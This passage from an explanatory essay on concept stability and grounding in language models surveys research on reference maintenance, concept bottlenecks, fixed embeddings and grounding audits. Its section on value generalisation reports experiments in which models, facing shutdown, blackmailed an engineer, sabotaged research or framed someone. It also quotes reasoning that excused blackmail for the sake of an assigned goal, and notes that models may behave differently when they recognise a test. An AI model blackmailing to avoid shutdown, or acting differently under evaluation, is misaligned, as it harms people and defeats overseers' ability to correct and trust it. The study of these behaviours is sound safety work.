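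Consent is a mixed case. A signature looks the same whether or not someone threatened the signer, so the document alone doesn't show whether they agreed freely. Their later behaviour and other people's testimony may. A concept like consent could be close to natural across a wide range of evidence, while an agent that checks only signatures follows a much narrower concept.

### The work of keeping a reference in place

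A concept can also keep its referent because something keeps correcting it. Many people with diabetes wear a glucose monitor, which has a sensor under the skin that produces a small electric current. The number on the screen indicates the current reliably, the glucose in the fluid around the sensor somewhat less reliably, and the glucose in the blood less reliably still, because each step can add error. To keep the number tracking blood glucose, designers correct for the sensor's ageing, and wearers of some devices are asked to compare the reading with a finger-prick test.

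This work is called reference maintenance. On one view of autonomy, a system that acts on its own in a changing world has to do it continually, because it can act only on its local states but needs them to keep indicating distant things. A state means a distant thing as long as the mechanisms connecting them keep working. The view doesn't require conscious intention, so it can apply to both evolved organisms and designed instruments.

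One should therefore check whether a model's vectors keep their referents, not only whether they stay in the same place. A vector can move and still keep its referent if the parts of the network that use it move too. It can also lose its referent without moving if the world changes around it. The fitted directions that flipped during Gemma's conversations would be a problem only if nothing compensated for the change. In a deployed language model, some compensation comes from outside, when users object or a program fails to run. An agent could do more of this itself by checking its patients' records against what the patients and their doctors report.

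However, maintaining a concept requires a standard to check it against. The finger-prick test provides one for glucose, but no instrument measures health. If an agent checks its concept of health only against a panel of blood tests, "healthy" will eventually mean whatever passes the panel. This is partly consistent with the view, on which maintaining a concept helps determine what it refers to. When people have set the goal, it therefore matters who corrects the concept. An agent that is very good at keeping its concepts constant could keep a mistaken one despite its users' objections.

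### Whether taught values carry over to new situations

Besides giving models instructions, developers train them to have certain values, using examples that can cover only a small part of what the models will later encounter. If training has given a model a value such as honesty, the model should also act on that value in situations that look nothing like the examples.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas. In one of them, a model reads in company emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the same engineer is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. Two others offer it a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. The researchers then trained copies of it on different material:

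| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour in almost the same situation as the test had only a small effect. To produce a second set with more ethical reasoning, the researchers generated the replies under an added instruction, for example to be transparent and respect established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant resists temptation in both sets but explains why more often in the second.

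The most interesting case is the advice in the last row, where the user could gain something by breaking a rule and the assistant only discusses what to do. Training on this advice matched the results of the larger set of dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth of the text. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, while training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on measures the researchers had kept separate. The quality of the replies was crucial. When Claude did not finish by rewriting each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

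Fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, together with documents about the constitution, also helped, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In further tests, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

These results come from a few invented scenarios and older models, and a model may act differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about being evaluated obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though models that scored better on the tests also tended to do better in real use. Seven months after the dilemma experiments, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works at the company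 that ran those experiments, so the success with ethical advice seems so far to be a promising exception.

#### Meaning or motivation

A model that blackmails an engineer might not count its threat as blackmail, or might not count blackmail as wrong. Either would be a fault in its concepts. It might instead apply both concepts correctly but give more weight to something else, which would be a fault in its motivation.

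The models' written reasoning mostly points to motivation. In a typical response before the additional training, the model acknowledged that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", called this an ethical grey area, and went ahead because its assigned goal mattered more. The word "blackmail" had kept its usual meaning. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what caused an action, and Lindsey notes that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The transfer from advising users to acting well is also mainly a change in what the model does, but it is some evidence about concepts too, because it would be surprising if the model judged other people's conduct with one set of concepts and chose its own with an unrelated set.

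In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed a set of principles, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents had differed. The examples fitted more than one rule, as with the function |x| and the triangle wave, and the documents influenced which one the model learned.

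Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model answers differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. This was true even of Claude Opus 4.5. The model had learned what the values were and that they were supposed to be Claude's, but it did not fully treat them as its own. This looks more like a failure of motivation than a misunderstanding, although it depends on what "you" refers to.

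Motivating an agent to pursue a stated goal would not make its concepts more stable. If an agent's concept of health has narrowed to normal test results, making it care more about its patients' health will only make it work harder to get normal test results.

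## Designs that build in a fixed semantic frame

If nothing fixes the meanings in a language model, an obvious remedy is to fix them by design, as the designers of early AI systems did. Shakey, a robot from the early 1970s, parsed sentences, interpreted them using a stored model of the world and planned its actions with the same symbols. Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, point out that programmers had carefully specified what those symbols meant. Systems that reason in logic also face the "frame problem" (an unrelated use of the word). Their programmers have to state that pushing a box changes its position, and also that it doesn't change the box's colour, the weather or anything else.

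Modern designs fix less by hand and leave more to training. They differ in which part of the network stays fixed, and so in what can still shift.

### Coordinates made of similarities

Training a network again usually gives every item new coordinates. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid this by describing each item through its similarity to a fixed list of anchors. If e(x) is the network's vector for item x, and the anchors are a₁ to aₙ, the relative representation is

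r(x) = ( cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₙ)) )

Suppose the anchors "river", "kitchen" and "road" have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and "trout" has (0.6, 0.8). The relative representation of "trout", its cosine similarity to each anchor, is then (0.6, 0.8, −0.6). A second training run might rotate every vector by 90 degrees and double its length, moving "trout" to (−1.6, 1.2) and "river" to (0, 2). The relative representation would stay the same. If the second run instead doubled only the first number in every vector, the relative representation would become (0.83, 0.55, −0.83). The method therefore depends on retraining preserving angles. The prediction loss doesn't guarantee this, though in practice training often comes close.

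The anchors of a Semantic Reference Frame only measure a network from outside. Here, a later network takes the similarities as its input, so the frame is part of the computation. This makes it possible to train a classifier on one encoder and attach it to another with no further training. Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier to tell good Amazon reviews from bad ones in English, then connected it to encoders for other languages. The anchors were English reviews and their machine translations. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100:

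| Language of the reviews | Ordinary vectors | Relative representations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 |

The gain is large, but classifiers can still lose much of their original accuracy, especially on finer distinctions. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they scored 73% to 82% with the encoder they were trained on and only 31% to 62% with a different one.

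The list of anchors stays fixed, but how similar "trout" is to "river" still depends on the network. The researchers also had to supply the pairs of matching texts across languages. If someone swapped the French translations of a glowing review and an angry one, the classifier would get misleading coordinates for every French review. The frame makes relations between words comparable across networks, but it doesn't connect any of those words to the world.

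### One token table for both ends

*Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) recommended using a single table as both embedding and unembedding, and many small models now do so. But after training, the shared table resembles an ordinary unembedding more than an ordinary embedding. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) likewise finds that the table is shaped more by its use in predicting output than by its use in representing input.

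Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weight Tying*, make the two ends consistent, which sharing a table doesn't do by itself. In their pseudo-inverse tying, both tables come from one token memory Z, with a row for each token, and one invertible matrix T:

embedding E = ZT⁻¹, unembedding W = TZᵀ

The columns of Z have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so ZᵀZ = I and therefore WE = I, no matter how training changes T. Converting any state into token scores and then summing the embeddings, weighted by those scores, gives back the original state.

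The embedding and unembedding tables can be perfectly consistent even though a token doesn't read back as itself. Suppose a state is a single number, three tokens have the memory values 0.6, 0.8 and 0, and T is 2. The embeddings are then 0.3, 0.4 and 0, and the unembeddings are 1.2, 1.6 and 0. A state of 1 gets the scores 1.2, 1.6 and 0, and weighting the embeddings by these scores recovers the state, as the design guarantees, because 1.2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.4 = 1. But the first token's own embedding, 0.3, scores 0.36 for the first token and 0.48 for the second, so it reads back as the second token.

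When Gu and colleagues continued training seven small models on new text, their method gave a lower training perplexity than ordinary tying for six of them. For one Granite model, perplexity fell from 32.5 to 15.8. But all three models trained from scratch had a higher perplexity with the new method, and the largest, with 1.2 billion parameters, reached 65.0 instead of 18.3. Gu and colleagues suggest that the constraint is too strict before a model has formed a useful geometry. Another possible cause is that, by default, they freeze Z after initialisation. A model trained from scratch then keeps random token vectors at both its input and output, and only the single matrix T can correct for this.

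Pseudo-inverse tying constrains only the input embedding and output projection, so the layers between them remain free. Gu and colleagues found token readouts that varied with context in both SmolLM3, which uses one table for input and output, and OLMo3, which uses two. Neither model uses pseudo-inverse tying.

### Token codes that carry no meaning

Other experiments fix the input table so that it can't contain meanings. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (Bochkov, 2025) used a standard compression method to turn a picture of each token's characters into a vector, which stayed frozen throughout training. Tokens of similar length ended up close together, whatever they meant. Yet the training loss fell almost exactly as it did in a model with a trainable table. A model whose token vectors came from random pixels also learned, but five to ten times more slowly.

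Bochkov also reports that the frozen table raised a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 11.4% to 22.3%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the increase isn't evidence of better reasoning.

Later models used codes with even less content. Bochkov (2026), in *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, wrote each token's number in the vocabulary as 16 binary digits and repeated them to fill the vector. In such a code, "salmon" resembles "trout" more than "gravel" only by chance. The model's perplexity averaged 2.36 over three training runs, compared with 2.44 for a learned table. Runs of the same design differed by 4 to 5%, so the gap is weak evidence that the fixed code works better.

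A learned table did have an advantage in larger models. Bochkov (2026), in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, trained five models of about 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, four of them with variants of the binary code:

| Test | Learned table | Fixed codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.7% | 42.3–44.5% |
| Most plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 57.8% | 51.4–53.3% |
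| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 72.7% | 70.5–71.5% |

Each model had only one run, but the first two gaps are well outside the tests' sampling error. A learned input table is therefore useful, though a model can learn a good deal about language without one. The relation between "salmon" and "trout" can form in the later layers and in the output table, which remained trainable. The fixed codes carry no meaning, even though they are stable because further training never changes them.

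### Layers of named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, one network scores the input on a list of named concepts that people can understand, and a second network makes a prediction from those scores alone. A restaurant review might score 0.9 for "good food" and 0.8 for "slow service", and the second network might then predict three stars. If the service was actually fast, a person can set the "slow service" score to 0 and see how the prediction changes.

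*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a fixed list of concepts can discard information that the task needs. If the list has nothing about hygiene, the second network gets no information about the mould the reviewer found. One remedy adds a channel without named concepts and trains it not to repeat what the named concepts contain. This can restore accuracy, but the prediction then depends partly on the unnamed channel.

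A named score can also encode other information while predicting its concept correctly, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Suppose the first network gives "good food" a score of 0.90 when a reviewer liked both the food and the prices, and 0.94 when the reviewer liked the food but not the prices. Both scores correctly indicate good food, but the second network can use the difference to infer what the reviewer thought of the prices. Someone who corrects the score to 1 will unknowingly change the information about prices as well. Almudévar and colleagues add a loss term that penalises information beyond the named concept.

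A longer list of concepts leaves out less. *Steerling*, the language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), has more than a hundred thousand concepts, and its developers hope to reach millions. No person could write and check definitions for that many. As *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes, some text classifiers already use language models to propose or refine the concepts, so the frame comes partly from the kind of system it was supposed to stabilise.

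*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list with captions. A frozen model writes several captions for an image, and an independent classifier sees only that text. The captioning model can't adjust its scores to pass hidden information to the classifier, because the two never train together. The captions can mention anything, including mould, but they are in ordinary language, so the classifier has to infer the meaning of their words from context.

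### Whole sentences as units

Meta's Large Concept Model, from late 2024, predicts sentences instead of tokens. A frozen encoder called SONAR turns each sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers and gives translations of the same sentence similar vectors. The model predicts the vector of the next sentence, and a frozen decoder turns that vector into words. Because the encoder and decoder are frozen, the mapping between sentences and vectors stays fixed while the model learns.

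If a story could continue with "She caught a trout" or "She went home", a model that predicts a vector directly minimises its average squared error by guessing halfway between the two sentences' vectors, where there may be no sensible sentence. Meta's researchers got better results from diffusion, which starts with noise and gradually refines it into one plausible vector. The model could also summarise text in many languages it hadn't trained on, because SONAR had already placed those languages in the same space.

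This shows what a fixed frame can do, but SONAR's vectors came from training on a statistical objective, mainly translation. Freezing them made them stable but gave them no new connection to the world. The space can also be fragile, since a small error in a predicted vector may change the decoded sentence. SONAR-LLM, a 2025 successor, still predicts sentence vectors but uses the frozen decoder to compute its loss on tokens, which is a return to the usual token objective.

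The position paper *From Found to Designed* (2026) treats concept-level training objectives and concept bottlenecks as points in one design space. It argues that developers should choose a model's concepts as deliberately as they choose its tokens or memory, but it doesn't recommend a particular architecture.

### Symbols joined to a language model

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between symbols, such as "trout – lives in – river". A language model can turn a question into a query, get an answer from the graph and put it into words. The symbols and the rules for combining them stay the same in every conversation.

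The hard part is mapping ordinary language to the right symbol. A graph may have one entry for the bank that lends money and another for the bank of a river. If a user asks whether "the bank" will flood, the language model has to choose between them, using the same context-dependent vectors as before. If it chooses the wrong entry, the inferences drawn from the graph will be valid but about the wrong kind of bank.

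A hybrid can work well when its subject suits a fixed language, as geometry does. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, a language model suggests extra points and lines, and a symbolic engine derives everything that follows from them. The second version, from 2025, solved 42 of 50 geometry problems drawn from the International Mathematical Olympiads of 2000 to 2024. Six of the eight failures were problems that its formal language could not express, even after the developers had extended the language to cover more kinds of problem. Everyday subjects such as health or fairness are much harder to express in a fixed language.

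### Auditing a claim of grounding

These designs fix different things, so asking whether each one is "grounded" gets one nowhere. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, replace the yes-or-no question with an audit. The auditor first states the context, the kind of meaning at issue, the disturbances the system should withstand and the cases that count. The audit then has five criteria:

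- Authenticity: the mechanisms that interpret symbols are inside the system. The strong form also requires that the system acquired them by its own learning or evolution.
- Preservation: single symbols keep their intended meanings.
- Faithfulness: whole expressions get their intended meanings, and the mechanism responsible contributes to success and persisted because it did so.
- Robustness: small disturbances change the meaning only a little.
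- Compositionality: the meanings of the parts determine the meaning of the whole, including in new combinations.

Quigley and Maynard tried this on a small network that learned to navigate a plane by trial and error. Each command named a landmark and a direction. For example, "red west" meant the point one unit west of the red landmark. Two of the eight commands never appeared in training. The network interpreted each individual word to within 0.1 units and carried out every command except "red west", one of the two new ones. Adding the network's own meanings for "red" and "west" would have given a point close enough to count as a success, so it had learned both parts but didn't combine them properly.

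Disabling the mechanism that took the direction into account made all seven successful commands fail. This showed that the mechanism contributes to success now, but not that training had kept it for that reason. The results of the robustness test depended heavily on the choice of disturbance. Shifting the network's internal state by 0.5 moved the interpreted position by 0.095 on average over random directions, but by 0.84 in the worst direction.

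One can apply the same criteria to the classifier that Moschella and colleagues trained on English reviews and then attached to a French encoder, and to language models without any added frame:

| Criterion | English classifier with French encoder | Plain language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authenticity | Training produced the networks, but researchers supplied the anchors and translations | Training produced the mechanisms, but a researcher's probe is not one of them |
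| Preservation | Not tested for single words | Seven models gave correct definitions 94% of the time |
| Faithfulness, accuracy | 78.5, compared with 90.1 on English reviews | After correct definitions, about 40% errors in writing and editing examples |
| Faithfulness, cause | 54.4 without the anchors; history open | Known for some mechanisms, such as induction heads; history mostly open |
| Robustness | 70.4 with anchors from Wikipedia instead of reviews | o1-preview's score on block puzzles fell from 98% to 53% after renaming |
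| Compositionality | Not tested | Results vary with the model and the combinations tested |

The last column combines results from different models, most of them now old, so it doesn't describe any one system. Quigley and Maynard also became more cautious about such general profiles. In their first version, they concluded that language models lack a history of selection for success in the world unless their training includes interaction with it. In the revised version, they don't judge language models as a class and ask for evidence about particular mechanisms and tasks.

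An audit also depends on the intended meanings the auditor supplies. Quigley and Maynard illustrate this with a formal interpreter whose designer assigns each word an object in a mathematical structure. The interpreter gets perfect scores for preservation, accuracy and compositionality because the test compares the designer's assignment with itself. Its frame is fixed, but nothing in the audit connects the object assigned to "cat" with actual cats.
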